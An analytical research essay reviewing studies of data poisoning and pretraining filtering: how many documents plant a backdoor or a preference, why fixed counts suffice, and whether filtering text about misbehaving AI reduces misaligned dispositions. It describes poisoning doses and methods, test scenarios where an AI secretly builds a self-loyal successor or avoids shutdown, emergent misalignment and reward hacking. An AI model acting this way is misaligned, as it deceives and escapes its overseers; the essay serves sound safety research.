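Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents for teaching the same backdoor. Some were conversations in which the assistant behaves in the planted way. Others stated in ordinary prose what happens when the trigger is present. One might expect the conversations to work better, since they look more like the situation in which the agent will later act.

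The statements worked far better. In the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary-looking trigger, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts when planted with statements and 3.2% when planted with demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites the responses that demonstrations teach but does not contradict the beliefs that statements teach. They did not test this explanation directly. The statements also came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in 20. Variety may help a model generalize, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this wide on its own.

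Zhang and colleagues also used demonstrations as their poisoned documents, and their gibberish backdoor persisted through post-training at a hundredth of this dose. How well demonstrations work seems to depend on how demanding the behavior is for the model.

If the finding carries over to natural text, a count of surviving documents is less informative. An essay asserting that AI systems deceive their makers might influence a model more than a story in which an AI system does so. Hu and colleagues point out that statements in ordinary prose are also harder for a filter to catch. The documents most likely to survive could then be the most influential ones, and researchers who measure recall mainly on stories and transcripts would miss this.

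### A planted preference without a trigger

Backdoors are an unusual proxy for the behaviors that filtering experiments usually study, because no other text in the corpus shows how to respond to the trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted something closer to an opinion, using text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and needed no trigger. This poisoned text competed with plenty of other web text about such companies.

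An attacker can post comments on other people's web pages. One estimate is that such comments could end up in about 0.13% of the pages in a web crawl after the usual quality filters. Their share of tokens would be much lower, because a comment of a few dozen words is a small part of a page. This would also make the comment hard to filter out, like a French quotation in an English essay.

The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoned text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They tested each model by comparing the probability it gave a sentence favoring the planted company with the probability it gave the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the planted company 52% to 55% of the time. Poisoned models preferred it more often, and the table gives the increase in percentage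 points. The token counts are each share multiplied by the approximate size of the corpus.

| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
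| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

The amount of poisoned text predicts the increase much better than its share does. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about the same number of poisoned tokens and shifted by similar amounts, although the shares differ tenfold. The same share of 0.001% moved the smallest model by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. This matches the fixed-count hypothesis, here for a behavior without a trigger. Larger models may also learn more from each example, and the experiment does not separate that from the effect of more poisoned text. Each run also drew its poison from only 40 short passages, so these amounts are a poor guide to how many different documents it takes.

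Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples, which removed most of the effect. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of what pretraining planted. The two studies differ in the behavior, the kind of poisoned text and the model sizes, which overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. It is therefore hard to say which trend would hold for a model of current size.

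Graf and colleagues' three doses can be read as a filtering experiment in which the whole cause is known. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.1%, a filter with 90% recall would cut the poisoned text to 0.01%, but the preference would fall only from 19.0 points to 18.7. The experiment would give a null result even though the poisoned text caused the entire shift. A filter with 99% recall would reduce the preference to 11.2 points, which careful researchers might detect. After fine-tuning, the increases at the same three doses are 2.6, 3.3 and 2.3 points, so anyone who compared only the finished assistants would have found no clear difference between a corpus with all of the poison and one with a hundredth of it.

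## Why would a fixed number of documents be enough, and when should it not be?

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor about as well in a model trained on 260 billion tokens as in one trained on 12 billion. If a model simply averaged over its training data, the larger corpus should have diluted their effect. Several explanations are possible, and they predict different things for documents that survive a filter.

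### Clean text barely opposes a rare trigger

Each pretraining update changes the model's parameters to make the text in the current batch more probable. Training on a document in which gibberish follows the trigger therefore makes gibberish more probable after the trigger. Documents without the trigger, such as recipes, have no direct effect on that probability, so they don't teach the model that ordinary text follows the trigger, however many the corpus contains. They can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because training on them changes the same parameters.

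Clean text may even help. In the fine-tuning experiments of Clarke and colleagues, a persona tied to a trigger grew stronger as they added clean examples, and they offer a small regression model to explain it. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the behavior. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger resolve this. The model also resists change, and the regression represents this resistance as imaginary examples without the behavior, of which *a* contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger. With *n* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the strength of the behavior on new prompts that contain the trigger is

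strength = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × N))

where *q* runs from 0, for clean text unrelated to the poisoned examples, to 1, for text that differs from them only in lacking the trigger. As *N* grows, the last term vanishes and the strength approaches n/(n + c). The amount of clean data no longer matters, and only the number of poisoned examples does, as the fixed-count hypothesis requires.

This account seems to fit pretraining, because each gibberish document in Souly and colleagues' study opened with ordinary text, and the rest of the corpus is full of ordinary text that continues normally. But Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier, and they treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis. They also found something the regression does not predict: at very low poisoned shares, more clean data weakened the effect again once a batch held fewer than one poisoned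 example on average. Surviving documents in a pretraining corpus are usually that sparse.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves an even simpler case exactly. A single artificial neuron sorts points into two classes, and an attacker shifts some of the training points in a "trigger" direction and swaps their labels. If the poisoned share of the training points falls a hundredfold, the shift needed for the attack to work grows tenfold for a neuron with fixed features, but only about threefold for one that adapts its features to the data, as real networks do.

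An attacker can therefore offset dilution with little effort, but with the same trigger, the attack would eventually fail as the corpus grew. The theory thus fits a required number of documents that looks constant over a twentyfold range better than one that stays constant at every corpus size. It also suggests that natural documents are at a disadvantage, because a phrase like "the AI" stands out from ordinary text much less than a string of rare characters does.

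### Larger models learn more from each document

Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution in the runs where the corpus grew with the model.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each corpus contained the same inserted book passages, biographies and exam questions, with up to 256 copies of each. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized nearly all of this material less well when it trained on the larger corpus. It also needed fewer copies to memorize the material than the 1-billion-parameter model did.

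Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, inserted facts between 10 and 10,000 times into the training data of models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters. Recall improved with repetition up to a point and then got worse. Recall peaked at fewer repetitions in larger models and at more repetitions with larger corpora.

Both studies removed text from their corpora that matched or overlapped with what they inserted, so little of the remaining text could have contradicted it. The best number of repetitions still depended on the size of the corpus, so a lack of contradicting text does not fully explain why a fixed number would be enough.

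Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution when they trained their two smaller models on between half and twice the usual amount of text. One likely reason is that 250 documents raised perplexity to about four times the threshold for success, so a moderate weakening of the effect could go unnoticed. Wei and colleagues measured texts that the models had only partly memorized, so a similar weakening would show.

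If model size and corpus size offset each other, the number of documents needed stays constant only when both grow together. Filtering experiments often train a small model on a lot of text instead, because that is what researchers can afford. Tice and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or about 72 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues. Each surviving document should have somewhat less effect on such a model.

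### Successive updates and fading traces

If a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the size of the corpus would not matter as long as the documents are in different batches. With batches of about 2 million tokens, the 10,000 surviving documents in the example corpus would appear in roughly one batch in 29.

But the 28 batches in between might undo some of what the model learned. Suppose that the trace of each document fades after a certain number of updates. What is left at the end of training is then roughly

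remaining effect = effect per document × documents per update × updates until a trace fades

Under the proportional hypothesis, doubling the corpus without adding target documents halves the number of target documents per update and so halves the remaining effect. For a fixed number of documents to be enough, their traces must last about as long as the whole training run, or something else must make up for the lost effect.

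Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured such traces in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty for the model, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the model's midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens with the chosen documents swapped in. The control was the developer's own run, which used the same data in the same order except for the swapped documents.

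In the 4,832 pairs where both documents were new to the model and one was inserted once, the inserted document gained 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) of log-probability per token over its partner, making each token about 2% more probable. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to the largest number tested. At 32 copies, each token was about twice as probable. After ordinary post-training, 89% of the effect of a single insertion remained.

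Across the whole stage of about 24,000 updates, the traces faded to 68% of their measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. But early documents also left stronger traces at first, because the learning rate started high and fell to zero. The two differences nearly canceled, so a document had about the same effect at the end of training wherever it appeared.

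This gives some support for counting documents alone, but only under that learning-rate schedule and at one run length. Wei and colleagues found that a model did not remember texts that appeared only in the first quarter of its training.

A steady gain from the first copy is compatible with a backdoor that fails at 100 documents and works at 250, because the two studies measured different things. Banaei and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a document it has already trained on, which can improve by tiny steps. A backdoor becomes visible only once the planted continuation is more likely than the ordinary ones.

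Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of gibberish after the trigger start at 1 to 1,000 and that each poisoned document raises the log odds by 0.0221. The probability of gibberish would then be about 1% after 100 documents, 20% after 250 and 98% after 500. We don't know how much each document adds for a real backdoor, and the gain might not stay proportional beyond 32 copies. But steady learning can produce what looks like a threshold, so survivors too few to produce a behavior may still have moved the model part of the way toward it.

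### What changes when other documents show the opposite

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that in a given context *n* training documents show a behavior and *m* show the opposite. A model that predicts the behavior with probability *x* has an average loss of

loss = −p × ln(x) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − x), where p = n/(n + m)

and this loss is lowest at x = p. A model that fits its training data perfectly would therefore imitate the behavior n/(n + m) of the time.

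For a backdoor, *m* is about zero, so the formula gives 100% even for a single document. This is clearly too simple, since 100 documents failed. Adding the resistance *c* from the regression of Clarke and colleagues fixes the problem:

share = n / (n + m + c)

The table sets *c* to 200, which puts the halfway point for a backdoor between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that worked.

| Documents showing the behavior | No contrary documents | 10,000 contrary documents | 1 million contrary documents |
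|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% | 98% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| 250 | 56% | 2% | 0.02% |

A filter with 98% recall moves a model from the first row to the second. With no contrary documents, the behavior barely changes and the experiment gives a null result. With a million contrary documents, the behavior drops from 33% to 1%, which a test with thousands of questions would almost certainly detect. The formula yields the fixed-count hypothesis when *m* is much smaller than *c*, and the proportional hypothesis when *m* is much larger.

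The calculation depends on which documents belong to the same context. Suppose a million documents show AIs behaving well, but most are about customer service or navigation, and only 300 show an AI that learns of its own shutdown and accepts it. If 100,000 of the 500,000 bad examples are about shutdown, a filter with 98% recall leaves 2,000 of them. The share of bad examples among shutdown documents would then fall only from 99.7% to 87%, despite the million good examples overall. A disposition might work like one broad tendency or like many narrow ones, and it would be much harder to filter out in the second case.

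The filter may also remove good examples. If it removed 98% of both the good and the bad, leaving 20,000 good and 10,000 bad, the share of bad examples would still be 33%. A keyword list that removes any document mentioning OpenAI, like the one Tice and colleagues used, will remove plenty of good or neutral examples. So low precision can produce a null result even if the proportional hypothesis is true.

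Real models do not match the frequencies in their training data exactly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines models trained on math problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. A model that matched frequencies exactly would favor neither, yet language models trained on contradictory answers tend to favor the correct one. A small group of documents could therefore have more or less influence than its share of the data suggests.

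### Damage to the whole model follows the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found a result that looks like evidence against a fixed count. They corrupted a share *ε* of the tokens in pretraining and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law:

increase in perplexity = C × ε^a

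The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The damage depends on the poisoned share, as the proportional hypothesis predicts.

But perplexity on clean text averages over everything a model can do, and a backdoor affects almost none of it. Halder and colleagues did not test for backdoors, and they poisoned a larger share of the data than the studies that do. A model can carry a backdoor without any visible damage. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

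Halder and colleagues' theory of their power law also suggests when dilution works. In their simplified model, each training example gives information about only one of many separate directions. When a direction has few clean examples, they cannot outweigh a single poisoned one, and the poisoned share of the data determines only how many directions are poisoned. When clean examples are plentiful, every direction gets some poisoned examples, but the clean ones dilute their effect.

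For one setting of the model, cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold reduces the total damage tenfold when clean data are scarce and a hundredfold when they are plentiful. A rare trigger resembles an extreme case of scarcity, since there is no clean text about it. Writing about AI is closer to the plentiful case.

### What must hold for surviving documents

The figure of 250 would apply to surviving documents only if they agreed with one another, little other text contradicted them, and they shared a context that the model can recognize. Poisoned documents meet all three conditions by design. The shared context matters a great deal. When Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, then removed the name from the training prompts, the effect fell to zero in all nine setups they tried.

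Documents that survive a filter for misbehaving AI are a poor match for the case where a fixed number is enough, because few of them share any distinctive wording. In one, an AI lies to avoid being replaced; in another, robots attack a city; in a third, a chatbot insults a customer. The words they do share, such as "robot" and "AI", also appear in many harmless documents.

This variety could weaken learning. If the surviving documents teach a hundred different things, each is covered by only a hundredth of them, and the model may learn none well enough to act on. Wei and colleagues found that such learning can be narrow. When they inserted paraphrases of exam questions into the training data, the models still failed to answer the original questions. They also inserted chats by invented users with distinct personalities. The models memorized the chats but did little better than chance at picking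 which of ten personalities matched a given username.

Variety could also strengthen learning, because a model that sees the same idea in many forms cannot rely on memorizing one wording. Wei and colleagues tested this with biographies instead of exam questions. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled more when it had been trained on paraphrases of that person's biography than on exact copies, at least at high numbers of repetitions. The most effective poisoned documents of Hu and colleagues likewise stated one rule in 50 different styles.

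Banaei and colleagues found an even broader effect. Training on scientific papers raised the log-probability of other scientific papers, which they never inserted, by 0.0421 nats per token. Being in the training data raised a paper's log-probability by only a further 0.0232, so most of what the model learned from these papers was common to all of them. A thousand stories about deceptive machines might add up in the same way, even with different plots. But the common gain may have been little more than the vocabulary and layout of scientific writing. Similarly, a model can learn how stories about deceptive machines usually sound without becoming more deceptive.

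## Do broad dispositions also need only a few documents?

A backdoor needs few documents partly because no other text in the corpus teaches the model a different response to its trigger. A disposition has no trigger, and a pretraining corpus contains much text that could strengthen or weaken it. Researchers have rarely varied the number of documents behind a disposition in pretraining, so it is hard to say whether a few surviving documents could still instill one. Tice and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, by both removing and adding text about AI.

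### Removing and adding text about AI

They trained four main models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model trained on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The other two trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

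The invented documents were based on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 4,174 questions, 2,671 of them from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it appear faithful while secretly loyal to the model's own values. In every question, the misaligned option offers something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown.

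For each article question, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the misaligned option, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents were news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each of the two models trained on roughly 7.4 million extra documents, or 5.5 billion tokens. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads beyond the situations the documents cover.

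They also trained versions that received the invented documents late, either only in midtraining or in a short stage added after it. These versions saw about 500 million tokens of invented documents, less than a tenth as many. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column gives the rate on the article questions after post-training, with an instruction that the model is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

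| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

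Filtering lowered the score by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. These drops are much larger than the one or two points of uncertainty that prompt wording adds to each figure, although each figure comes from a single training run. Adding good examples lowered the score far more than removing bad ones did, and it worked nearly as well without the filter (9%) as with it (4%).

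### Saturation or weak influence

The smallest change in the table is the most relevant to surviving documents. Adding 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AIs throughout training raised the score by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. This could be because the natural text about bad AIs was already enough for the full effect, so millions more documents added little. It could also be because such documents have little influence in any quantity.

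Nobody knows the natural dose of text showing AIs behaving badly. The filter removed 46.5 billion tokens from the main pretraining stage, but most of that text was probably harmless. The invented documents raised the dose by about a tenth if all of the removed text was of this kind, but nearly twelvefold if only 1% was.

Neither explanation fits the rest of the table well. Weak influence doesn't easily explain why the score fell from 45% to 31% after filtering, unless the drop came from the harmless text that the filter also removed. Saturation doesn't easily explain why the late additions raised the score to 67% and 74%, which shows that a model at 45% had room to get worse.

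The model with misaligned documents throughout and the model with them only in midtraining got the same midtraining data, including the same 500 million tokens of invented text. The first had already trained on 5 billion more tokens of the same kind, but it scored 51% and the second scored 67%. The extra tokens therefore seem to have lowered the score by 16 points. Tice and colleagues found that the heavily exposed model became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents at the same rate. They have no clear explanation for this.

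If that result isn't a fluke of single runs, the score for this disposition does not simply rise and level off as documents are added. If it eventually falls, removing some of the documents could raise it. That would weaken the assumption behind filtering experiments that surviving documents can only shrink the measured effect of filtering.

Each test question has two options, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% may therefore mean that the added documents made the model less decided rather than more inclined to misbehave. Only the late additions pushed a model clearly above chance.

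The late additions also give a loose upper limit on the number of documents needed. The 500 million tokens are several hundred thousand documents, and a fraction of those was probably enough for most of the effect, since scores settled early in midtraining. Even that fraction is hundreds of times more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor. But Tice and colleagues didn't test smaller amounts, so the real requirement could be much lower.

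### Where the remaining 31% could come from

The filtered model still chose the misaligned option in 31% of cases. Surviving documents are one possible source, since nobody knows how many the filter missed. They were evidently not enough to keep the rate at 45%, but they could account for part of the remaining 31%.

Text that isn't about AI, which the filter would not target, is at least as plausible a source. The corpus still contained novels, history and forum arguments in which people lie, grab power and avoid punishment. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful answers makes it misbehave on unrelated questions, is evidence that such text can supply a bad character. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none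 was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the medical advice, the filtered model answered a question about gender roles by claiming that men should hold most of the power to make decisions. Whatever it drew on for that answer had survived the removal of nearly all discussion of AI.

The test itself probably contributes too. A model that has read almost nothing about AI may not understand what is at stake in a question about successor models, and confusion pushes its score toward 50%. A personality test that Tice and colleagues also ran before post-training shows some sign of this. Although filtering improved the model's score on the first test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They attribute this to a poor grasp of how an AI should behave, which moves answers closer to random choice.

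Some models also favored whichever option came first, and the unfiltered model did so most strongly. Because every question appeared in both orders, this bias too pulls scores toward 50%. But for most wordings, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so the bias can explain only a few points of the difference between 45% and 31%.

The scores of 4% and 9% after training on aligned documents show that the questions themselves don't force a high score. We would need to know how confident the model was in each wrong answer to tell whether the 31% was mostly guessing or a real tendency.

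### What post-training changed

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. The safety examples mostly concerned users asking for something harmful, not an AI deciding how to act when its own interests were at stake.

Without any instruction about the assistant's character, the unfiltered model fell from 45% to 35% and the filtered model stayed at 31%, so the effect of filtering shrank from 14 points to four. If the researchers had tested only the finished assistants, with this prompt and one run per condition, they could easily have reported a null result. With the instruction "You are an AI assistant", the gap was nearly ten points, so whether the experiment finds a clear effect depends partly on the prompt's wording.

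Post-training also reversed the order of two models. The one with misaligned documents throughout ended at 21%, below the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with many early examples of bad behavior represents that behavior more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. But the models that got the same kind of documents late stayed above 40%. The timing of the documents seems to have mattered as much as their number.

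### Does filtering only work on knowledge?

The disappointing results of filtering for dispositions may reflect a general limit. O'Brien and colleagues noted that their filter for weapons-related biology left models lastingly ignorant of the subject, while filters for toxic and otherwise harmful text had done much less in two 2025 projects. In one, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful web text into versions that explain the risks. In the other, Kenneth Li and colleagues pretrained small models on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. In both, models pretrained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing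 several examples of bad behavior also worked on them.

Both projects explained this by proposing that a model must understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this holds only for tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing anything precise. They suggest that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the small share of documents that contain it, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning the fact.

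The distinction seems useful to me, but the evidence behind it is weaker than it looks. The filtering results for harmful text mostly concern how well a model resists attacks after safety training, whereas filtering experiments usually test whether the removed text made the model behave badly in the first place. Toxic text could easily make a model more toxic before safety training and also make that training more effective. Filtering would then look useful or useless depending on when researchers tested the model. The model with misaligned documents throughout shows this pattern, scoring 51% before post-training and 21% after it.

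In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering also reduced a disposition by 14 points, a partial success.

Knowledge is also less contained than the argument requires. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and generated all the training documents themselves, so they knew exactly what each one contained. They counted a statement as harmful if it answered a request to hurt someone, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B". They removed every harmful document and kept statements of side effects, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". The small model they trained (135 million parameters) still gave the harmful answer in 31% of attempts when an attacker supplied the opening of its reply, and in 43% after fine-tuning on harmless data.

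The model had inferred the reverse statement from the one that remained. When Li and colleagues also removed every mention of a harmful effect, both rates fell close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 73% to 54%. So even a filter with perfect recall can fail to keep out knowledge that related text implies.

I think knowledge and dispositions differ in how many kinds of document can teach them. Few documents other than biology papers teach the details of a virus, but thousands of kinds of document teach that a cornered agent might lie. The main worry with knowledge is therefore how many targeted documents got past the filter, while the larger worry with a disposition is the documents that nobody counted as targets.

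*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a recent null result that fits this. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and, for one version, removed all documents that a classifier rated as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. It then gave each model moral dilemmas to see which values it prioritized. The filtered and unfiltered models both favored learning and creativity. But the classifier targeted harmful text in general, not text about AI, and documents it rated as mildly unsafe stayed in, so the result doesn't show which text the values came from.

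### Small doses in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies have measured the effects of small doses of trait-bearing data much more often, because each run takes little compute. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Questions about safety and harm were the most affected, but the misalignment also extended to questions about everyday relationships and the model's worldview.

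Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. In finance, health and law, the model's moral alignment fell noticeably only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, which is over 4,500 examples. In coding, the mixture made no difference. The 75% threshold is only a rough indication, because the paper's discussion section contradicts it by describing a sharp rise in misaligned answers at 10% to 25%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. In a related test, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely after a model had trained on insecure code.

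This is quite different from the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, which barely depended on the amount of clean data. With emergent misalignment, the correct answers directly contradict the wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers matters, as the proportional hypothesis predicts. But when the total stays at 6,000, the number of wrong answers rises and falls with their share, so this design cannot separate the effect of one from the other.

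Dilution may hide the trait without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient with harmless recipes for other dishes. A model trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes looked aligned on standard questions. But it misbehaved at a substantial rate when the question mentioned fish or the sea, and the rate rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The model had learned something close to a backdoor, with fish as the trigger. I see no reason why a pretrained model could not also hold a disposition that standard tests miss because it appears only in some contexts.

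None of these counts carry over to pretraining. A pretrained model has already learned how villains, cheats and careless advisers talk, and fine-tuning may only need to make it adopt one of those characters. During pretraining, the model has to learn the character from documents mixed in with billions of others. A few hundred examples could therefore be plenty for fine-tuning but far too few for pretraining.

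One experiment, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), does connect pretraining with later fine-tuning. Researchers pretrained small models on artificial data, varying the share of misaligned answers from 32.5% to 100%. They then fine-tuned the models on a narrow set of misaligned answers and measured how far the misalignment spread to other subjects. On the easiest task, the share made little difference, and the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% as the share increased. Bad examples in pretraining can therefore make a later trait broader, even where their effect would not show up in an ordinary test. But the lowest share was almost a third of the data, so the experiment did not test the tiny shares that a filter leaves behind.

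### Documents about a trait

Synthetic documents are more like natural pretraining text than question-and-answer pairs are, since they look like articles and reports. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that had already finished pretraining, on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with being a helpful and honest AI. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on chat examples with a similar message. The documents contained about 27 times as much text on the subject as the chat examples did, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The model also became more compassionate toward humans, whom the documents had not covered.

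Training on 3,000 documents was therefore enough to shift a broad value, but the advantage was gone after a further 5,000 unrelated training examples. The test also favored finding an effect, because the model trained on nothing but those documents in that stage. In a pretraining corpus, the same number of surviving documents would be scattered among hundreds of millions.

There is similar evidence for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite an experiment in which documents claiming that language models often reward hack made a model do it more, and documents claiming the opposite made it do it less. The experiment doesn't establish how many documents this effect requires, and it again involved adding documents rather than filtering them out of a corpus.

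The largest replication so far suggests that such effects may be limited. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents and another on 230,000 aligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training but no safety training, so that nothing else would push them toward good behavior.

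On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original results, and smaller still on the textbook questions. Seven tests of chat behavior showed no consistent difference between the aligned and misaligned copies, and the misaligned copy did better on one of them, a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well on every chat test as the copy with no extra documents. The three models were indistinguishable when averaged over tests of the model as an agent, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

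OpenAI's researchers offer two explanations. The documents may teach any model that AI misbehavior is something to think about, whichever choice the AI in them makes. Or 340 million tokens may be too few. If the second explanation is right, this disposition needs well over 230,000 documents in a model of that size, and a decent filter would leave too few to have an effect. I don't find that explanation very convincing, since the same documents did change the answers to Tice and colleagues' questions. It seems more likely that the documents taught the model how to answer such questions but little about how to behave elsewhere.

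Model size complicates this further. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added short reflections by a well-behaved AI to about a tenth of all pretraining documents. Compared with ordinary pretraining, this reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about two points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by about 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The smaller model alone would have given something close to a null result. The reflections also shifted the model's values only when they were present from the start, while Tice and colleagues got their largest effects from late additions. The two studies used different tests and kinds of text, and I don't know which difference matters.

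### Traits in text that looks harmless

Some data can shift a disposition even if it would pass a content filter. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had all passed a content-moderation check. The models still became more misaligned on a multiple-choice test of 15 kinds of failure. Training on a random half of the examples did not halve the effect, and on three of the four models it gave the worst result of the methods tested. A filter that predicted each example's effect on the model did better, though on a broader test with GPT-4.1 its advantage was within the margin of error.

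Subliminal learning is the extreme case. In the 2025 study that first described it, a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists picked up the trait. A filter's recall is meaningless for such data, because no single document shows the trait and a human reader would find nothing to label.

This effect probably matters less for pretraining than for fine-tuning, because it depends on the two models having started from the same or nearly the same parameters. A model pretrained from random parameters usually doesn't share a starting point with the models whose output it is trained on. The practical risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model that started from nearly the same parameters, but a pretraining filter couldn't test that case.

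### A dose-response curve, but for images

Nobody seems to have published a pretraining dose-response curve for a language model's behavior that reaches down to a few hundred or a few thousand documents, but there is a good one for image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on image collections that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, most of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures, and counted the unsafe results.

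| Images in the collection | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

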